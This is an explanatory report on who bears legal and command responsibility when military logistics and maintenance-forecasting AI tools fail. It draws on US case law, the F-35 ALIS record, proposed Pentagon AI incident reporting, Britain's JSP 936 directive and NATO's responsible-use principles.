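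The commander's readiness report may be hard to fault, because it could have been correct on the day the commander signed it. The R rating counts equipment that is fully mission capable at the time of the report, and a truck with a failing bearing still drives. Section 117 of Title 10 requires the readiness reporting system to be "objective, accurate, and timely" and to include predicted changes, so a broken forecast could put the whole system in breach. But the statute gives that duty to the Secretary of Defense and sets no penalty for a wrong prediction. A commander who knew that the tool had stopped working and still passed on its forecast of a healthy fleet would be in far more trouble.

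Most discipline never reaches a court. A general can reprimand a subordinate commander, or remove one after losing confidence in their ability to command, without proving a crime. This happened after a Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicle sank off southern California in July 2020, killing eight Marines and a sailor. Investigators found that the vehicles had been in poor condition and that the troops had not completed their escape training. The Marine Corps relieved the battalion commander and the colonel above him, and later removed their former division commander, a general, from his next post. No forecasting model appears to have played a part, but the case shows that a mechanical failure can lead to discipline for operational commanders, well above the people who maintain the vehicles.

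The others would be harder to discipline. The steward and the program manager may be civilians, and the military code generally doesn't apply to civilians in peacetime. At worst, they would probably lose their jobs, and to fire them their employer would have to identify a duty they had neglected. That is difficult in the steward's case, because the Army's 2025 data memorandum makes the system owner responsible for data quality. The authorizing official has little to worry about if the update was secure, even if it led to the wrong units being sent. The vendor's staff answer to the vendor, although anybody who knowingly lies to the government about a material fact can be prosecuted.

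No published court-martial decision seems to have depended on whether a service member should have followed or ignored a machine-learning forecast. In such a case, the court would find it hard to decide how a reasonable mechanic or commander would respond to the forecast. It might treat the forecast like a warning from an experienced colleague or like a line in the technical manual. Ignoring the forecast would put the accused at much greater legal risk if the court treated it like the manual.

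### Who pays?

The injured soldier can't sue the government, even if everyone agrees it was careless. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950), ruling on cases that included a soldier's death in a barracks fire, the Supreme Court refused to apply the act to injuries that arise from military service. A road march is clearly part of that service. In 2019 Congress made a narrow exception for malpractice in military hospitals, but it covers administrative claims rather than lawsuits. Suing the mechanic or the steward personally wouldn't avoid the rule, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant in such cases.

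Instead she gets military medical care and disability benefits, which don't depend on fault. A civilian whose car the truck hit in Kentucky would have a better chance in court, though the government would probably rely on an exception for decisions that involve policy judgement. That exception might cover a decision to stop checking hubs by hand to save labour, but probably not a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

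This arrangement can lead a program to set its forecasting tool's threshold too high, because the program doesn't pay for the injuries. Suppose replacing a bearing costs $2,000 and an average failure costs $20,000 in towing and repairs. Dividing the first cost by the second, as before, gives a threshold of 10%. If one failure in a hundred also causes an injury that costs the government $3 million in care and benefits, the average failure costs another $30,000, and the threshold should be 4%. A program manager who looks only at the maintenance budget would leave every truck with a failure risk between 4% and 10% on the road.

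The bar on lawsuits also removes a common way to get an explanation, because lawyers in a lawsuit can demand documents and question engineers under oath. Auditors and Congress have to demand explanations instead. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports a letter from Democratic lawmakers who worried that the department had put adoption ahead of governance and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. The letter concerned operations in general, and a truck with a bad wheel bearing is unlikely to get the same attention.

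### Suing the vendor

*Feres* doesn't protect contractors, so an injured soldier may try to sue the company that built the tool. The families of the men who died in the amphibious vehicle sued its manufacturer. The main obstacle to such suits is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a military contractor can escape liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

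Each condition is hard to apply to a trained model. The Army might have specified that the tool must catch 80% of failures, but it probably never approved the model's millions of weights, and the vendor may not understand them individually either. A court could find that an 80% target is not a precise specification. It could find the opposite if Army engineers had spent months reviewing the training data, inputs and test results with the vendor. The soldier's case would be strongest if it concerned a feature the Army never considered, such as the missing check for implausible temperatures.

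Deciding whether a drifting model still matches its specifications is just as hard. The vendor could argue that it delivered the model the Army tested, and that the Army then changed the sensors. The soldier could reply that the specification required 80% sensitivity in use and the tool no longer achieved it. The answer would depend largely on whether the contract requires a level of performance at one acceptance test or for the life of the tool.

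The Court included the warning condition so that contractors would not keep quiet about risks, but it applies only to dangers the contractor knows about. This gives vendors a reason not to monitor their models closely, since closer monitoring will reveal more dangers that they have to report. The Army can correct this by requiring monitoring in the contract, which would at least make failure to monitor a breach.

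Ordinary commercial products may get less protection. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, and it saw no strong government interest in how their hatches open. A maintenance assistant that the Army buys off the shelf looks a lot like a stock helicopter, while a model that the vendor trains on Army records to the Army's requirements looks more like the one in Boyle.

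The vendor of a forecasting tool could also argue that the commander chose to send the truck. In *Carmichael v. Kellogg Brown & Root* (2009), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim for a soldier gravely injured when a contractor's truck rolled over in a military convoy in Iraq. The military had chosen the route, the speed and the spacing of the vehicles, and the court would not judge those decisions. This argument is stronger in a war zone than on a training road. The vendor could also dispute whether software counts as a "product" under the laws on defective products, which American courts have not settled. No reported decision appears to apply *Boyle* to a machine-learning model, so both sides would have to argue by analogy with the helicopter escape hatch in that case.

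The Army could claim against the vendor under the contract, but its position weakens once it has accepted the tool. Under the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes that amount to fraud. The missing temperature check might count as a hidden defect, but drift that began months later, after the Army's own update, probably would not. If the vendor had billed for monthly drift checks that it never carried out, the government could sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses, though the money would go to the Treasury and not to the soldier.

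The mechanic could also have to pay. The Army can charge soldiers for property they lose or damage through negligence, usually up to one month's basic pay, but it must show that the negligence caused the loss. This procedure is much quicker than a dispute with a vendor, so the person who signed for the truck could be the only individual who pays for a software error, which would be a strange result.

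### When the F-35's software grounded healthy aircraft

The best-documented case of commanders having to decide what to do about bad logistics software involves the F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). Lockheed Martin built it to manage the fighter's maintenance, spare parts and flight records. ALIS was also meant to help predict faults, but the problems described here came from missing records and fixed rules, not from machine learning.

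Many F-35 parts need an electronic logbook that records their identity, history and remaining life. If the logbook is missing or wrong, ALIS can't confirm that the part is safe, even when it is new and correctly fitted. Users at five American F-35 locations told GAO for a 2020 report that records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing, and that ALIS then signalled that an aircraft should not fly although the ground crew knew it was safe. Squadron leaders sometimes flew the aircraft anyway and accepted the risk to meet their missions. One Air Force unit estimated it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds because ALIS didn't work as it should.

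In a 2019 audit, the Inspector General found that the department had spent up to $303 million on labour since 2015 dealing with spare parts that arrived without usable logbooks or were otherwise not ready to install. It could expect to spend up to another $55 million a year. Some bases kept parts in use by tracking their flying hours by hand, so a recording error could leave a part in an aircraft past its safe life. The audit also found that the department might have overpaid Lockheed $10.6 million in performance fees because it had not checked the aircraft availability figures the fees depended on.

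The wrong people had to answer, in all four senses of the word. Lockheed could correct most of the records, but mechanics spent years working around them, and the government paid for that time. The squadron leaders took responsibility for each flight, though they had neither built the software nor lost the logbooks.

Their position also shows how blame can push people to follow software. Suppose 19 of every 20 ALIS warnings come from a bad record and one from a bad part. A squadron leader who overrides all 20 will be right 19 times, but if the last aircraft crashes, there will be a record of the warning against flying it. A leader who grounds all 20 loses 19 usable aircraft for a while but will probably never face an investigation. With the truck, the pressure is to send it out. A commander who sends out an unflagged truck can point to the tool if it breaks down, whereas one who keeps it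 back on a hunch has to explain why the convoy was short. In both cases, following the software is safest for the commander's career. This incentive causes over-reliance separately from automation bias, and training people to think more critically won't remove it.

### Many hands and one commander

So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because accepting responsibility can become a ritual that ends the inquiry, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets each member escape blame. He argued that individuals should answer for what they contributed unless they have a good excuse, such as ignorance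 or compulsion, and that being one of many is not a good excuse.

In the truck accident, ignorance excuses the commander more than the steward or the vendor. The commander could hardly have known about the Celsius error. The steward knew that the temperatures had dropped and could have found out why with a few telephone calls. The vendor knew that flags had fallen by a fifth and had the best tools for finding the cause. On Thompson's approach, the steward and the vendor both deserve more blame than the commander, although neither did anything as visible as sending a truck onto the road.

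The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the wrong person when such systems fail. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A light in the control room seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Public accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

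In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore after its crew became confused about which console controlled the steering and engines. Ten sailors died. The ship's commander and a chief petty officer later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, although neither had chosen the design of the controls. The National Transportation Safety Board found that poor training and oversight had contributed to the collision, but also that the design of the touch-screen controls had made errors more likely. The Navy decided to bring back physical throttles.

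Defenders of military tradition can fairly reply to both writers that armies already solve the problem of many hands by naming one person. Under US Army regulations, commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". They can delegate tasks but not that responsibility. The rule gives one person a strong reason to ask awkward questions before an accident and prevents a dead soldier's family from being sent from office to office, though it isn't meant to measure blame precisely. Higher commanders can also be held responsible, as they were after the amphibious vehicle sank. The Navy likewise removed the admiral in charge of its Seventh Fleet after the McCain and another destroyer had fatal collisions in the same summer.

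This reply works well for a badly trained crew, which a commander can watch and train, but it is much weaker for a data feed. The battalion commander had no right to see the vendor's monthly report, received no notice of the update and couldn't order anyone to reverse it. The steward works for the Army's logistics staff, and the program manager reports through a separate acquisition chain. The lowest official with authority over both of them and the commander may be the Secretary of the Army, who is too senior to be told about hub temperatures.

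The commander still had some authority. The battalion could have kept checking hubs by hand, or checked a sample of unflagged trucks each month. If it gave up an easy inspection because of one successful test, the commander should answer for that choice. But before holding the commander responsible for the forecast itself, the Army would have to supply the test results for similar trucks, notice of every change to the sensors or the model, and the name of someone who can stop the tool. If the commander had all three and ignored them, the case for command responsibility would be as strong as it is for a badly trained crew.

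### Reporting incidents before someone is hurt

In the truck example, the best chance to prevent the injury came in March, when three people had each noticed part of the problem. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would give them somewhere to report it. The Secretary of Defense would set up one program for the whole department and name an official to collect reports, look for patterns and issue alerts. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises contractors, wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) that no federal program at the time monitored AI incidents comprehensively.

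The draft defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, materially degrades "mission performance or reliability" in real or realistic conditions, or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm (a near miss). The near-miss clause fits the Celsius error best because it would cover the error in March, before any wheel had come off. The tool less clearly "caused" the later injury, since the bearing failed by itself and the tool only failed to warn anyone.

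The draft's wording on degraded performance could let less obvious failures go unreported. A report is required only if the system degrades the mission, and a drop in the model's accuracy may not meet that test. In the earlier cost example, the degraded tool was worse than the healthy one but still better than no tool. The draft doesn't specify which comparison to use, so a program manager who wanted to avoid a report could compare the degraded tool with having none.

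The official would sort each report by whether it needs a response across the department, within one program or at a local level. The rules are strictest for department-wide responses, which require a written plan to correct the fault and confirmation that any fixes in the plan are in place before the system can stay in operational use. This would amount to a power to suspend a tool, which the existing rules mostly don't assign to anyone. For a fault within one program, the official would coordinate whatever response the Secretary thinks appropriate, such as new tests or limits on use. The Celsius error would probably be handled at the program level, so the trucks could keep running on bad forecasts while the offices discussed a response.

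### What protection would a reporter get?

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected channel. The department could not retaliate against them, or take action against their jobs or contracts, "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley Rein notes that this may protect contractors less than they hope. If the vendor reports the Celsius error and the Army then finds that the vendor had skipped its monthly drift checks, the Army can still penalise it for skipping them.

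That limit is partly reasonable, because a company should not be able to excuse its own negligence by reporting it. But the people who know most about a fault are often the ones who caused it. The rules in civil aviation are more generous. Under a NASA-run scheme, pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the regulator learns of it another way. The scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Congress could offer similar protection to a system owner who reports a bad update before it hurts anyone.

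Other parts of the draft are also vague. It requires "prompt" reporting without giving a number of days, and Wiley Rein finds it unclear who would have to report. The official may issue alerts "as appropriate", so a battalion using the tool might not hear about a fault that someone else reported. The most useful provision may be the annual report to Congress from 2027 to 2031, because even a rough count of incidents would improve on the present public record. The report would give the number of incidents and the main trends, and it must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex.

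### What happened to the proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the act on 8 December. It combines the bill the House passed on 22 July with the one the Senate committee reported on 16 June. The House version of the release runs to 4,110 pages (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The act was not yet law that evening, and the two chambers still seemed to be taking different routes to passing it.

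Several headings from the May draft reappear with new numbers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 217 covers a repository of test facilities. Section 219 covers the monitoring and cyber protection of weapon systems, and the equivalent section in the May draft would have had the Secretary try feeding the monitoring data into logistics and maintenance systems. Section 154 deals with GAO's recommendations on the F-35's technical data and on contract incentive fees, both of which caused problems with ALIS. The incident program was in the May draft's title on cyberspace, and its wording there is only a proposal until it is confirmed in that title of the final act.

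The fiscal 2026 act already requires a security framework for AI that covers incident reporting, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The framework targets risks such as theft, tampering and supply-chain weaknesses, so it might not cover an honest mistake like the Celsius update.

In a separate effort, the White House's AI task force in October 2026 put Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a way for AI labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Michael's office also oversees the Pentagon's AI office and the board that removes barriers to fielding AI quickly. The official collecting the incident reports would therefore also be under pressure to speed up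 adoption. That doesn't necessarily corrupt the process, but aviation avoids the problem by having pilots report to NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

A Senate bill from the same month would put duties on the contractors themselves. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed it for companies whose AI deals with the department are worth $100 million or more. The Secretary would have 180 days to issue the rules. Companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

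These deadlines are much firmer than "prompt", but the bill probably wouldn't cover the truck case. It is aimed at the makers of frontier models, and a company that forecasts wheel-bearing failures for one service is unlikely to have a $100 million contract. The seven days also start only when the company discovers that a problem is material. If a vendor saw its flags fall by a fifth and didn't investigate, the seven days might never start.

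## How do Britain, NATO and other allies assign these duties?

Britain's main rules on military AI cover software that forecasts supplies as well as software in weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, lists "logistics planning" among the uses it covers, alongside surveillance software and language models for personnel departments. It leaves out search engines, predictive text on phones and ordinary office software whose output carries little risk.

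The directive also treats a broad range of techniques as AI. Its chart of typical techniques includes linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data, so even a simple forecast of pump failures from flying hours could count. A fixed limit on a vibration reading presumably would not. The directive sets no minimum number of users. The American depot tool, with 60 planners, was too small for the assessment that Congress required, but a British equivalent would have to follow the directive, with paperwork scaled to the tool.

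It is less clear how strictly the rules bind. The directive separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, but its cover note calls it in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that can't comply yet have to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The directive is also internal policy, so the ministry can change it without Parliament's approval. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, which made one due by November 2026, but it does not appear to have published a new version.

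### The officer responsible for AI

Each main organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). By October 2025, 17 had done so, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They include the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force, and Defence Equipment and Support, which buys and maintains equipment. Each organisation's executive board must also send an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check, to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

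The ministry describes the RAISO's role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". RAISOs do not develop, test or certify AI, nor are they responsible for putting it into operation. If a tool for predicting gearbox failures misses one, the Army's RAISO answers for whether the Army had named the right people and given them a way to raise concerns. The people who run the project manage most of the risk of a bad forecast.

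RAISOs matter more when a tool moves from one organisation to another. If Defence Equipment and Support passes a gearbox tool to the Army, the RAISO at Defence Equipment and Support must ensure that the Army has proper lines of accountability, and the Army's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the tool. American officials had to work out who would take over the 18th Airborne Corps's command software as the corps prepared to leave Europe, and under the British rule they would have had to settle that before the handover.

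### Who approves at each level of risk?

Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Physical injury counts as a harm, so the rating is relevant to helicopters.

| Ethical risk | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
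| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The ministry planned to put its framework for assessing these risks in Part 2 of the directive. *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics discussion cards, lists Part 2 as unavailable to the public, so outsiders can't work out a particular tool's rating. A gearbox tool that only adds warnings to existing inspections would probably be rated minor or moderate, so the Army could approve it. One that let mechanics keep gearboxes in service past their normal replacement date could cause a helicopter crash, so it might well be rated major.

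Officials rate the risk that remains when the safeguards are working as intended. This gives teams a good reason to add safeguards, but the rating holds only while they keep working. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 parts, the tool missed four failures a month when it was working properly. If hand inspections caught three of those, officials would rate the tool on one undetected failure a month. If squadrons then stopped inspecting because the tool had done so well, and a sensor change degraded it, 10 failures a month would go undetected.

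The directive requires teams to manage risk throughout a tool's life, and to repeat the ethical assessment when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest that the risk has changed. But if a squadron drops an inspection, the software's scope and outputs stay the same, so somebody would have to realise that the rating relied on that inspection and tell the project team.

### The gearbox tool in British service

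Suppose the British Army wants a tool that forecasts when its Apaches' gearboxes will need replacing. The developers must keep three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one to test it during development and one for a separate team to verify it. If the tool will take over from fixed replacement intervals, the project must consider whether the performance the Army accepted from those intervals is still good enough. Both requirements would help a commander decide whether to rely on the tool.

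British military aviation also has an older safeguard: named officers, called duty holders, are personally accountable for risks to life in the flying they control. They must stop routine flying if they can't keep the risk tolerable. The ministry introduced this system after an RAF Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. A 2009 review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, which preceded the change, found that the aircraft's written safety case was full of errors and that the ministry had let financial targets distract it from safety.

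A duty holder who learned that the gearbox tool had failed could therefore ground the helicopters, but learning of the failure would be difficult. A British duty holder might know no more about a sensor update than the American battalion commander knew about the switch to Celsius. The directive partly recognises this by stating that the behaviour of an AI system is not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder.

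The British directive is firmer than the American test manual about stopping a tool. The manual calls for a means to disengage a misbehaving system, while the directive requires that a system behaving outside its acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use" until the right level of management has reviewed it. The directive does not specify who takes it out of use.

Whoever sets those bounds should compare the tool with its fallback. In the earlier cost example, the fallback of replacing parts at fixed intervals cost 140 units. Ignoring the risk of a crash, a tool with a 5% false-alarm rate is cheaper if it catches more than about 61% of failures. A bound of 80%, the tool's sensitivity at approval, would remove it while it was still saving money.

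The two countries differ most in how they assign responsibility for data. The US Army has standing posts for it, with a steward for each domain. The British directive instead requires those in charge to identify a responsible person for each factor that contributes to a tool's results, and gives "the correctness of data used in machine learning" as an example. It does not specify which post that person should hold. The project must also record where its data came from and track every version of any data that influence the output.

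A team that followed the directive closely might have caught the Celsius error. Under the directive, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. One example given for accuracy is that training data should come from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the equipment. But this is a "should", and the responsible person may belong to a single project. Two projects that use the same repair records could name different people, who might correct the same field differently. The ministry's separate policy on information and data may settle such conflicts.

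| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | Testers judge the evidence and an authorizing official accepts the security risk; the mission owner needs no separate signature to rely on the tool | The approver depends on the risk rating; after a transfer, the new RAISO accepts the risk of use |
| Who can stop it? | A mission owner can stop relying on it; no rule names who suspends it for everyone | The ministry must withdraw a tool that is outside its bounds, but the directive names no post; a duty holder can stop flying |
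| Who holds the data duty? | In the Army, the steward sets requirements and the system owner ensures quality | A person identified for each tool |
| Who monitors it? | The program manager must plan for monitoring | Monitoring is compulsory, but the directive names no post |
| What is public? | Laws, manuals, memoranda and critical audits by GAO | Part 1 of the directive and a summary of the annual statements |

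### Does the British system work?

In October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence described its work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage", and every RAISO statement reported that the biggest challenge was finding enough qualified people. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Several needed more consistent contract terms, a problem the Pentagon shares. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) had already noted that "Responsible AI is not free", because it requires money for needs such as training and technical assurance.

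The public summary also concludes, from what the organisations reported about themselves, that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. Outsiders cannot check this because the summary does not count the ministry's AI tools, give their risk ratings or describe any that failed. The Pentagon's shortage of staff for responsible AI is public because GAO counted the staff. American oversight may look worse than British oversight partly because outsiders can see more of it.

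Some evidence from November 2026 suggests that the ministry, too, lacks complete information about its use of AI. Drawing on a freedom of information request, Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. The directive requires staff to label documents made with AI's help, but without central tracking it is hard to know how often they do. The request concerned policy documents, so the ministry may keep better track of its maintenance software.

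Project teams have more help than they had in 2024, but they may have less time. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry technical advice, has published a handbook on applying the directive at each stage of a system's life. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that software and AI have gone through a three-month fast lane since April 2026, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average to award. The faster process is an improvement, but a team that wanted to try a thirty-day forecast on working helicopters before signing a contract could complete at most three rounds in that time.

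### What NATO can and can't require

In 2021 NATO and its members committed to six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles cover every type of AI application, which would include a forecast of spare-parts demand. Reliability requires well-defined uses and testing throughout a tool's life, and governability includes the ability to switch the tool off. The list closely resembles the Pentagon's 2020 list, with lawfulness added. NATO kept all six principles when it revised its strategy in July 2024.

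The principles don't override national obligations, and NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which promotes them, has little power over members. NATO describes the board as a forum for members and a focal point for its work on responsible AI. Each country nominates one expert, who may come from outside government. The board writes toolkits and shares good practice, which members can take up "on a voluntary basis". Nothing in its published role lets it inspect a member's logistics tools or order a member to switch them off.

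It has somewhat more authority over the alliance's own commands and agencies. One of these, the NATO Support and Procurement Agency, buys and manages spare parts for members. If the agency used a model to forecast demand, the project's owner would have to assess periodically whether the model followed the six principles. The published text makes this a self-assessment and does not mention anyone outside the project checking the answers.

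NATO's projects will also have to comply with a certification standard once the board issues it. The board began work in February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, last updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion, so the standard is probably almost three years late. In 2025, members agreed on a plan to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months.

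Even a finished standard would not show a squadron how often a tool is right, because it is meant to be a process standard, which covers how people develop the tool. Two teams could follow the same approved process with different repair records, and one could still produce a model that misses half of all failures.

Australia and Canada do not appear to have published an equally detailed division of duties for AI in military logistics. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would apply to a maintenance model only if the model also had a civilian use.

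### When the data belong to an ally

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes military AI adoption across NATO's European members as uneven. A country with a forecasting tool will therefore often operate beside countries that have only the data.

Suppose a British officer commands a multinational brigade in Estonia and uses a British tool to forecast how many trucks will be available next week. Half of the 200 trucks belong to another ally. The British commander is the mission owner, but the ally's officials are responsible for the data on its trucks. If a number looks wrong, the commander can't order the ally's clerks to correct it. The ally's data steward can order the correction, but doesn't answer for whether the brigade gets its supplies.

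The forecast could be wrong even if every record is right. Suppose the British army counts a truck as available only if it can do all its tasks, while the ally counts any truck that drives. The ally reports 80 of its 100 trucks as available, but 16 of those can't tow a trailer. A planner who needs to move trailers would expect 80 trucks and get 64, even though the ally's steward could check all 100 records and find no mistakes.

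An ally may also share too little. American readiness data are often secret, and American officials have to approve their release to a foreign force. They might release only a unit's overall C rating. A C-3 could mean that trucks are broken, or that the trucks all work but the soldiers need more training. A model that forecasts transport from C ratings would produce the same forecast in both cases.

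Some countries that fly the F-35 worried about how much of their maintenance data reached Lockheed Martin and the US government through ALIS, the aircraft's logistics information system. The program responded by developing a filter that lets each country block or delay its data. The filter protects a country's secrets, but it could also leave gaps and delays in the shared data that developers can't explain when they train a model on it.

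Under the British directive, the RAISO must make sure that foreign AI and data meet British policy before Britain uses them, usually through people working closer to the project. When Britain shares its own AI or data, the RAISO "should" check "as far as possible" that the ally will use it in line with that policy. But British officials have no right to inspect an ally's motor pool, so the check may amount to asking the ally and accepting the answer. The ministry admits that how to make its rules work with those of its partners is still "a live discussion".

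Other allies have noticed the same gap. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection for the Australian Army, name differing assurance standards and the division of responsibility between countries as challenges in developing AI with partners. NATO's data policy might help, since its aims include "trusted" and "interoperable" use of data (NATO, 2024). But under the alliance's logistics doctrine, each country keeps ultimate responsibility for supplying its own forces, so a NATO commander may be able to request better data but not require it.

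Britain has gone further with Ukraine, which isn't a NATO member. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an agreement of August 2026 lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The agreement seems to be mainly about combat, but similar data on vehicles would be very valuable because most training data includes so few wartime failures.

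Ukrainian records would also be easy to misread. Suppose they list 30 broken truck axles in a month without giving causes, and shrapnel broke 20 of them. A British model trained on those records could count all 30 as wear and predict three times as many wear failures as it should. The directive requires a record of where data came from, starting at the point of collection, but a mechanic changing an axle under fire may have had no time to make one.

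An ally can also cut off the software or data it supplies. Cole and Wilkinson describe fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch", because Britain relies so heavily on US technology, and ICDS argues that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States. A data feed is even easier to stop than software. If the ally in Estonia withdrew its truck data after a political dispute, the brigade would have to rely on last week's figures and phone calls, so it should know in advance whom to call.

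As a precaution, Britain and the ally could test the model without moving any records. Britain would send the model to the ally, which would run it on 1,000 old cases and send back four numbers, for example 16 correct flags, 49 false alarms, 4 missed failures and 931 parts correctly left alone. Britain would learn that the model caught 80% of failures on the ally's equipment, without having seen any truck's history. If the ally repeated the test on newer cases and reported 10 correct flags and 10 missed failures, the rate would have fallen to 50%, and both countries would know that something had changed.

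Under the directive, a model has at least the same security classification as its training data, so Britain might not be able to send the ally a model trained on secret readiness records. The two countries could instead agree to test it together at one secure site, which is slower but still much better than assuming that British results apply to the ally's trucks.

The countries would also have to agree on what "available" means, how much notice each gives before changing its records, and who can suspend the forecast for the whole brigade. The brigade's chief of logistics is the obvious choice to hold that power, but each country would have to agree to this before the brigade deploys, because the British directive binds only the British and NATO's board can only advise.
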